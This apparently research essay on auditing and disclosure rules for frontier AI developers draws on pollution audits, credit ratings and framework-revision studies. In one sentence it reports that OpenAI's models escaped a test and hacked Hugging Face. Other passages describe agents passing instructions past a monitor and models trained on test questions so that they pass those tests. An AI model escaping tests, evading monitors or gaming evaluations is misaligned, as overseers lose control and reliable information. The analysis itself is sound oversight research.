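The expectation gap is accountants' term for the difference between what readers think an auditor has established and what the auditor actually established. IFAC's *Sustainability Assurance* (2024) tries to narrow it by telling readers that a check may cover only some topics, such as climate change, and may provide a lower level of assurance than an audit of financial accounts. The IAASB guide says the practical difference between the levels may be "challenging to understand".

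Limited assurance ranges from work that raises a reader's confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential" to work that falls just short of reasonable assurance. One provider might interview head office and compare this year's emissions with last year's, while another might visit the factories and recalculate the total from fuel bills. If neither finds a problem, both can write that nothing came to their attention. Readers could see the difference in the summary of work that a limited report includes, but only if they look for it and know what a thorough check would involve.

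Short summaries make the gap worse. "The auditor identified no material deviations" and "the auditor concluded that we complied" could easily lead to the same headline, although an auditor may be able to say the first after only a quick look. In Illinois the developer will publish the high-level summary, so it will have some choice over which wording to use.

### What "substantially complied" implies

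In the Illinois phrase "substantially complied", the word "substantially" refers to materiality, or how much non-compliance the auditor can overlook. It leaves open whether the auditor must provide limited or reasonable assurance, which is how sure the auditor must be. An auditor could be nearly certain that a developer mostly complied, or only slightly confident that it complied in full.

Other wording points towards reasonable assurance. The Illinois General Assembly called for an "independent audit", asked "whether" the developer complied, and required the lead auditor to sign a statement "certifying the results". A report that nothing had come to the auditor's attention to suggest non-compliance would hardly establish whether the developer complied. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that American accountants normally use for audits of financial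 statements, which give reasonable assurance.

But the Act doesn't specify a level of assurance. It also doesn't require the auditor to be an accounting firm, so a safety consultancy might interpret the same words according to its own field's practices. The Act's limits on note-taking and copying would also make it harder to gather the evidence that reasonable assurance requires.

The difference could matter a great deal. Suppose a developer promised 200 safety tests in a year and skipped ten, and the records show which. An auditor who picks 20 of the tests at random has about a 34% chance of missing all the skipped ones, while an auditor who picks 60 has about a 3% chance. Both could write that the developer had substantially complied. But if one developer in five had skipped ten tests and the rest had skipped none, about 8% of developers with clean reports would have skipped tests after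 the smaller check, and under 1% after the larger one.

The Act leaves the auditor to decide how many skipped tests, or which ones, would make a deviation "material". If the developer doesn't redact too much, an expert could try to judge the audit's depth from the report's description of its methods. California's proposed climate rules are simpler for readers because they would require every assurance report to name the standard and the level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a similar scale for AI audits. The Illinois law doesn't prevent an auditor from stating a level voluntarily.

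## What companies leave out when they report

A sustainability report can mislead without containing any errors. If a company reports its minor emissions accurately and omits its worst ones, a check of the published figures will find nothing wrong. Disclosing favourable facts and leaving out unfavourable ones is called selective reporting. A well-known argument in economics holds that selective reporting shouldn't work, because readers will draw their own conclusions from what is missing.

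### Why silence should give a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made the argument in 1981. Suppose five AI developers run the same safety test and score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Each can publish its score or stay silent, but none can lie. Readers know the five scores but not which developer got which.

Suppose five developers have scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If none of them publishes, readers' best guess for each is the average, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 would look better if readers knew their scores, so they publish. The other three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the one with 30 also publishes. Readers can then work out that the silent developer scored 10. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked reliably, governments would only have to stop companies lying, and could let them decide what to disclose.

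Readers in this example know that every developer ran the test. Dye in 1985, and Jung and Kwon in 1988, showed what happens when a silent company may have nothing to report. In a second example, there are ten developers, two at each level of safety, and only one of each pair has run the test.

| Developers | Number | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, scored 90, 70 or 50, and published | 3 | 70 |
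| Never tested, so silent | 5 | 50 |
| Tested, scored 30 or 10, and stayed silent | 2 | 20 |
| All silent developers | 7 | 41 |

Readers who understand all this will guess a score of 41 for each silent developer. A tested developer that scored 50 will therefore publish its result, while those that scored 30 or 10 will withhold theirs, and the one that scored 10 will look 31 points safer than it is. If nine in ten developers had run the test, readers would guess about 24 for the silent ones, and only tested developers that scored 10 would withhold their results. So a law that made every developer run a test would make silence more revealing, even if nobody had to publish the result. But for some dangers, a developer can credibly explain its silence by saying it has no reliable test. Loss of control, for example, has no accepted measure.

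Readers also have to be suspicious enough of what a company leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game. One player knew a number and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who had to guess it. The first player gained from a high guess and the second from an accurate one. The first players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many guessers guessed too high when the number was withheld, unless they played repeatedly and were told how accurate each guess had been. Players withheld numbers partly because they expected guesses to be too high, and on average they were right.

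Readers of AI safety reports will get little of that feedback. If a developer omits a fault, it may not come to light for years, or ever.

### Which harms polluters disclosed

Environmental reporting gives researchers a way to measure omission, because outsiders can estimate what a company in a given industry probably emits. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a study they published in 2016 with a third author, Zhou, used estimates from the data provider Trucost for 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They gave each company a score:

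selectivity = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of estimated damage those indicators cover

In one example, a railroad looks very open because it discloses 22 of its 27 relevant pollutants and resources, or 81%. But those 22 account for only 51% of the railroad's environmental damage. Its score is the difference between the two shares, 0.81 − 0.51, or 0.30. The five it leaves out may include methane and nitrous oxide.

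In a draft of the study, the average score was −0.10, which means the typical company reported a larger share of its damage than of its indicators, so it was not hiding its worst harms. A steel maker can do this by reporting only its greenhouse gas emissions, which make up most of the harm it causes. But scores ranged from −0.94 to 0.63, so some companies hid a good deal.

Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they reported. An increase of one standard deviation in damage went with a selectivity score about 0.10 lower, a little under half a standard deviation. The link was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person or better protection for civil liberties. That fits Marquis and Toffel's explanation that heavy polluters expect critics to catch selective reporting. Companies listed on foreign stock exchanges were also less selective.

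This result is fairly encouraging for AI, since critics already watch the leading developers closely. But part of it may come from how the score is calculated. Greenhouse gases often dominate a heavy polluter's total, so a company that reports that one figure honestly gets a low score, and the study's controls for industry may not remove this effect entirely. A bigger problem in applying the result to AI is that critics have less to compare a report with. Marquis and Toffel could spot omissions only because national pollution registries show what each industry releases, and no registry lists the dangers a frontier developer should find in its own models.

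Companies seem to choose more freely what to report when outsiders lack such a benchmark. *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* used ClimateBERT, a language model trained on climate text, to analyse disclosures by companies that had endorsed voluntary guidelines for reporting climate-related financial risk. It found that the endorsements were mostly cheap talk and that the companies tended to report risks of little importance to investors. *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions* (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022) then ran a version of the model on 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. It found that voluntary disclosure frameworks remained susceptible to cheap talk, while targeted initiatives involving direct engagement with companies reduced it. These methods probably understate the problem, because a language model can recognise vague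 wording but can't detect a risk that the company never mentioned.

### What a mandate changes

A disclosure law requires companies to report only the items it lists. Companies can reduce what they have to report, as some US manufacturers may have done by switching to chemicals that weren't on the list. They can also word a disclosure too vaguely for anyone to check, or change the baseline that readers compare it with.

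A developer may also rationally break a disclosure law if obeying it would expose the developer to a worse penalty under another law, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). California requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. A developer that had trained on pirated books could therefore lose far more by obeying the disclosure law than by breaking it.

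The same reasoning applies to safety, though the penalties are higher. Under SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A written admission that a safeguard failed could cost the developer more than that if someone later sued over a death.

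### How much AI developers disclose

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on 100 indicators covering how they build, test and distribute their main models, but it does not score safety itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
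|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |

The method partly explains these falls. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators in 2025, and had to gather evidence themselves on six companies, including Anthropic, that had not submitted their own reports. The 2024 rise also needs caution, because much of it came from companies disclosing new information at the researchers' request, on an average of 16.6 indicators. An outsider who keeps asking with a standard form can therefore get a good deal of information, but companies may stop answering when the questions get harder. Some also withdrew information they had given before. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025.

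Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all scored in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If unravelling were happening, the most careful of the five would disclose more to separate itself from the rest. IBM scored 95 out of 100, which suggests that disclosing the facts was possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

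The index also found a pattern like the railroad's, in which most companies disclose the results of many tests on their models but say too little about the methods for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlapped with the tests. This matters because a model trained on the questions in a safety test might refuse those questions and still answer similar ones.

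Sometimes the whole report has come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its name for the same kind of document, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. In effect, each company defined its own promise to report in a way that excluded the new model.

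A law with a numerical threshold leaves less room for this. But SB 53's threshold is the amount of computing used to train a model, which Wan and colleagues found is among the things companies are most secretive about. So when a report is missing, an outsider often can't tell whether the company broke the law or the law doesn't cover the model.

### What the first Californian filings disclose

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said in February that it was too early to assess in detail how such laws would affect risk management. There is now some evidence about the documents themselves.

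California, like Illinois, requires a large developer to publish the results of its risk assessments with each new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer that already gives this information in a system card complies. Careful developers therefore had little to add, and the law should mainly change reporting by companies that had been publishing late, selectively or not at all.

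The public learns less about models that developers use only internally. Developers periodically send summaries of the risks from these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only the officials who receive these summaries could judge how informative they are.

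The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five developers, including Meta and xAI, with fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. But it says the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who has the authority to decide.

A developer's framework is also the baseline for an audit, and the developer can change it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions. For eight of these revisions, the developer published some account of the changes, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only that account would learn of each material change and its direction.

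In their accounts of what had changed, developers did not identify 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. For 134 of these, they gave only a general hint, for example that they had made their requirements less prescriptive, without saying what changed or how. They did not mention the other 118, or 30% of the total, at all. Developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

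Some of the lost commitments matter a good deal for audits:

- Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by the example of AI research running at twice its 2020–2024 pace. The new version dropped the number, and the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".
- OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside research and government access. The revised framework left outside evaluation to its discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.
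- Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Its long explanation of that revision did not mention the change.

Anyone could find these changes by comparing the two texts. Developers also added 173 new commitments across the twelve revisions. A weakness of Zhu's method is that Claude models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only person who checked it. When other models coded a sample, their coding often differed on whether an account had fully announced a change or only hinted at it. Their results still showed that most changes went at least partly unannounced and that most changes to existing commitments weakened them.

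SB 53, like the Illinois law, requires a developer to justify any material change to its framework, but a developer can do this without listing what it changed. The rate of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. These revisions show no sign of improvement, but eight are too few to show that the law had no effect. xAI's revision between December 2025 and June 2026 made 44 material changes, at least half of which weakened the framework, and Zhu found no published account of the revision. Whether that broke the law depends partly on what counts as a "material modification", which SB 53 doesn't define.

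Anthropic has done more than SB 53 requires in some respects and less in others. It endorsed the law, arguing that developers should be transparent about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven framework revisions, but not for the largest. It also wrote a separate framework for complying with SB 53, with an itemised changelog covering four versions. But it has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

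Unannounced changes could seriously weaken the Illinois audits. If a developer drops a safety test from its framework in March and stops running it in April, an auditor the following January may correctly find that the developer ran every test its framework required. Readers would learn about the dropped test only if the auditor compared versions of the framework and chose to report the change.

California has no such auditor. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues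 also want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### When a secret is a good reason for silence

SB 53 permits redactions on grounds such as trade secrets and security, which are much the same as those in the Illinois law. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*.

Some of these redactions will be justified. Suppose a developer reports in its risk assessment that its monitoring software misses instructions that AI agents pass each other in a certain format. Publishing the format would help people evade the monitor, but this may also be the most damaging fact in the document. The more serious an unfixed weakness is, the stronger the security case for redacting it, so an honest developer and an evasive one would redact the same paragraph. Once the developer has fixed the problem,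 the security case is much weaker, but by then few readers will go back to the report.

Trade secrets cause a different problem. Suppose that for the five developers from the start of this section, publishing a test score means revealing methods that rivals could copy, which harms each developer as much as losing 25 points of reputation. The developers with 90 and 70 still publish. The one with 50 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 25, while outsiders would judge a silent developer by the average of the three lowest scores, which is 30. Outsiders then can't tell this ordinary developer, which is protecting a real secret, from the one that scored 10.

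How much a reader can infer from a redaction depends on how often sound developers make one. Suppose, as before, that one developer in five has a serious hidden fault, and that 90% of faulty developers and 80% of sound ones redact something under "cybersecurity". The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, so a redaction raises the chance of a fault only from 20% to 22%. If the permitted grounds for redaction were so narrow that 60% of faulty developers and 10% of sound ones redacted anything, the ratio would be 6 and the chance would rise to 60%. In the first case, readers who assumed that every redaction hid a serious fault would usually be wrong, and would be punishing developers for keeping useful information from attackers.

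Governments can avoid some of these omissions by receiving facts that the public doesn't. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should report about models they use internally, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each category, and the list is intended for private reports to governments as well as public documents. Confidential reporting removes most of the security objection, but not the fear of lawsuits or penalties. If a developer sends the government only a summary and chooses what goes in it, it can also leave out a fault without redacting anything.

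## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Nearly all third-party auditing follows the auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who sees everything a company left out of its report can disclose it, but may hesitate if the company can hire someone else the next year. The Illinois law forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still replace an auditor whose report it dislikes.

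Researchers can rarely measure how much this arrangement distorts reports, because they need accurate independent data to compare the reports with. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists measured the distortion by sending a second team to check the auditors' reports.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already included several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

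The safeguards evidently didn't work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480, for an audit. Taking and analysing all the required samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

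To find out, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. They called these second measurements back-checks. Auditors at plants under the existing system did not know anyone would check their work.

The clearest results were for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney gas, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. The back-check readings did not cluster just below the limit, as they would have if plants had been running their equipment to stay barely legal. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had,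 perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to measure.

A clean dust reading was therefore very weak evidence that a plant was within the limit. Even if every plant that the auditors reported as over the limit really was over it, they had still passed 52 of every 59 plants that were over. A clean reading lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best.

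### What happened when plants lost the choice

The researchers and the regulator took all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and changed the rules for a random half of them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
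- The engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits would be checked.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports that a reading was within the limit fell by about 80%. The table combines all the pollutants. Its last two rows are calculated from the study's estimates, assuming that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal.

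| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44% | 39% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of over-limit readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was really over it | 34% | 8% |

The reform didn't end false reporting. Auditors in the new system still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14% in that range.

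Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

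The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when they found less than 1.5 times the limit. So more accurate audits changed conduct, but apparently only where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

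More accurate audits also do nothing about plants that refuse to be audited. Under both systems, between a quarter and just over a third of plants filed no report each year, and Duflo and colleagues think especially dirty plants were among them.

### Which part of the reform worked

Random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks began together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and report as before if there were no back-checks, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if assignment weren't random.

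The bonuses came a year later, which gives some separate evidence of their effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses began, while reports from the other plants stayed level. This suggests auditors became more honest when they were paid for accuracy, provided nothing else changed at the same time. The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Audit firms that had recently had a reading back-checked at a plant under the old system then reported more accurately at such plants, presumably because they realised they might be checked there too.

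Some audit firms in the experiment worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where someone other than the plant had chosen and paid them. This rules out the explanation that the reform simply attracted better auditors. The firms knew how to measure pollution and already held state certificates, so a licensing scheme that tested only their competence would have missed the problem. That is a reason not to expect too much from accrediting AI auditors alone.

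The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was too bad for a fair comparison, and that nobody needed an expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than ones the plants picked themselves. The direction of the result was predictable, but Gujarat had kept the old system for 13 years before the trial, and that system had more safeguards on paper than Illinois has now.

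Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor without input from the regulator or the auditor, and plants pay a fixed price. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing companies with which they have financial or professional links. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules leave payment to later guidelines and don't mention the conflict of interest it can create. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

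### Factory inspections

Western brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on child labour, wages, working hours and safety. These audits can fail badly. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected standard for working conditions, and a few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

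| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | −0.6 |
| Somebody on the team had audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more auditing course | +0.14 |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | +0.35 |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | almost +0.5 |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year added less. A graduate degree made no clear difference. So job-specific training seems to matter more than general education, and a new auditor finds things that a returning auditor misses or forgives.

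Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they couldn't tell whether auditors who listed more violations were more accurate or just fussier. But the only obvious reason for auditors to be fussier when the brand pays is that the brand wants to know about violations.

In this study, auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory paid, a much smaller effect than that of the full set of reforms in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so few factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. The two studies measured different things in different industries, but together they suggest that letting a company choose its auditor does more harm than having it pay. If so, a developer could keep paying for its audits, as Gujarat's plants do now, as long as somebody else picked the auditor and set the price.

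### Credit ratings after issuers began to pay

Until 1974, the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its bond ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch but no longer different afterwards.

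The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

But higher ratings can be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. Its proposed explanation is that a company shares more private information with an agency it has hired. On this view, S&P's earlier ratings were lower partly because S&P had less information.

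Both findings could be right. Favouring the issuers who pay most does more harm than raising every rating by the same amount, because it moves some bonds above others that are just as safe. If S&P had raised all ratings equally, investors could have allowed for it, and the bonds would have stayed in the same order. Better information could still have outweighed the harm from favouritism overall, without removing it.

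Later evidence is mixed too. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) suggests that investor-paid ratings lean towards what suits clients' existing positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. Insurers or large customers who paid for AI audits might also want particular answers.

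Long relationships look more harmful. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. Investors paid less for those companies' bonds, which suggests they had noticed.

### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people. It belonged to the mining company Vale. Four months earlier, the German certification company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable.

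Much of what happened between the inspection and the certificate is still in dispute. According to allegations in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary reported problems with the dam's drainage as early as March 2018, and Vale largely ignored its recommendations. TÜV SÜD's staff noted during an inspection that the dam didn't reach the required stability factor, a measure of its strength against the forces acting on it. They allegedly then switched to a new, faulty calculation method that the dam passed, instead of refusing the certificate. TÜV SÜD denies the allegations.

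Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught* reports that Brazilian authorities found Vale had also hired the local branch of another firm, Tractebel, to certify the dam in September 2018. Yet TÜV SÜD issued the declaration that September. A certifier in that position knows that if it refuses to sign, it may lose the client and another firm may sign instead.

BTW Media reports that the mining regulator recorded stability declarations for the dam in March, June and September 2018, and classed it as low risk, though with high potential damage. Vale reported no safety problem in its own inspection entry that December. These reassuring records were not independent of each other, because they all depended on Vale or on firms it paid.

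TÜV SÜD has said that its declaration described the dam's condition at the time, and that a "very comprehensive" report accompanied it. Even if that report contained every relevant warning, someone who read only the declaration would have read that the dam was stable. Readers of AI audits could have the same problem if a developer publishes a reassuring summary and redacts the pages that qualify it.

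Financial auditing has had similar failures. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company, while also earning large consulting fees from it. Enron had hidden large debts and collapsed in 2001. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade, until Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. These cases show that a respected auditor can miss or overlook an enormous problem, but not how often this happens, because few people hear about the cases where an auditor or certifier refuses approval and the problem is then fixed.

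### Do reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

Defenders of the auditee-pays model reply that an auditor's business depends on its reputation, because companies have no reason to hire an auditor that readers don't trust. They add that victims of a bad audit can sue.

The economists who ran the Gujarat trial also tested the argument about reputation. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired themselves. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the back-checks found, though the gap was statistically significant for only seven. The worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations, while a few were accurate.

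The accurate firms survived and seem to have earned more. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy charged about 12% more than one at the 25th, although with so few firms this could be chance. The more accurate auditor's clients were also about 22% less likely to have the regulator close them, cut off their utilities or impose another costly penalty. This is probably because the regulator knew which auditors were honest, so clean plants could hire them to prove they were clean, while dirtier plants bought cheap reports from other auditors.

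So reputation supported some honest auditors but didn't make the rest honest. Readers who knew the auditors well could learn something from a plant's choice of auditor, even if they distrusted most of the reports. The same could happen with AI if officials or insurers learn which auditors are strict and ask why a developer avoided them.

Leniency can also be profitable when everybody knows about it. *Do rating agencies benefit* found that Moody's and Fitch both collected larger fees and gained market share after a recalibration that gave their clients better ratings.

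Fear of lawsuits or a damaged reputation deters an auditor from doing a bad audit only if somebody is likely to discover it. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $20 million from a developer over ten years and will lose all of it by writing a harsh report. A lenient report has a 1% chance of ending in a scandal that would cost the auditor $500 million. The expected loss from leniency is $5 million, so an auditor that cared only about money would be lenient. If back-checks raised the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected loss would be $100 million, and the same auditor would report honestly. Gujarat's back-checks may have worked in a similar way, by making discovery likely rather than by making the penalty large.

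Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had a reputation worth far more than Enron's fees, and the firm broke up within a year of Enron's collapse. That penalty came too late to change the audits. The partners who dealt with Enron also had more to gain from keeping the client than the rest of the firm did.

Liability has also been slow. In February 2020, Brazilian prosecutors charged Vale and TÜV SÜD with environmental crimes and 16 executives with aggravated homicide, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD Vale criminal lawsuit re Brumadinho dam collapse filed in Brazil*. Both companies contest the case. The criminal hearings began only in February 2026, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026). Prosecutors in Munich expect to finish their own investigation at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

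More than 1,400 people and municipalities are also suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for 3.2 billion reais, according to *Brumadinho case moves forward* (2026), by the claimants' law firm, Pogust Goodhead. The case began in 2019, and after three days of hearings in May 2026 the court still planned to hear experts and witnesses. An auditor might well fear a lawsuit of that size, but the manager who signs a certificate this year could have retired before any court decides whether the auditor was negligent.

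### A market with about five clients

Frontier AI has only about five leading developers, so each client matters far more to an auditor than a single plant did in Gujarat. An audit team there could take up to 15 plants, so a full team that lost one would have lost about a fifteenth of its work. If three firms shared five AI developers, each would have one or two clients, and a firm that lost one would lose at least half its business in this market. A large accounting firm could absorb that loss, but a small specialist in AI safety, which is more likely to understand the models, might have to close.

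The shortage of qualified auditors could make lenient reports harder to get. If only three firms could do the work and all three were strict, a developer would have no lenient firm to hire. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that American experience shows this isn't enough without regulation. The shortage also helps only if outsiders control who counts as qualified. In Illinois the developer makes that decision first, so it could avoid the three strict firms by hiring an unknown fourth.

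Random assignment would still be possible with so few firms, but each exclusion would matter more. If one firm had advised a developer and another had just hired half its staff from that developer, only the remaining firms could be drawn. Short and colleagues' results favour sending new people on each visit, but a new team might need months to understand how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

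An assigned auditor may also hope to sell the company other services. In Gujarat, 44% of the plants under the old system hired an environmental consultant in 2010, and on average they paid more for the consulting than for an audit. The firms that audited plants also sold consulting. A firm that audits an AI developer for a modest fixed fee could be hoping for a much larger contract, perhaps to test models or improve security, unless the rules forbid it to sell both.

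Some reviewers depend on AI developers even when they take no fee. To test a model before release, an evaluator needs access from the developer, with enough time and few enough restrictions to do the work properly. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant such access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A developer that disliked one report could give the evaluator five days instead of three weeks next time. Outsiders would see only a thinner report, and might blame the evaluator.

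Paying auditors from a central fund wouldn't solve this problem, and the credit rating evidence suggests it could make things worse. If companies share more with reviewers they hired themselves, an assigned auditor may be more independent but see less. A legal right of access to documents, staff and models would reduce this conflict between independence and access, because the auditor wouldn't need the developer's goodwill. Illinois gives its auditors a right to the necessary materials, but evaluators who test models voluntarily have no such right. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for a favourable auditor, and they want people to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors.

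Back-checks would be harder to copy than random assignment. In Gujarat a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the readings. A second AI auditor could likewise rerun a test on the same version of a model, or recount the releases that had gone ahead without a promised test. But if two auditors disagreed about whether a developer's safety staff had enough authority to delay a launch, no measurement could settle it. Paying a bonus for matching the second opinion might then reward auditors for guessing what the other would write.

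## Public scores and harm figures tested against real outcomes

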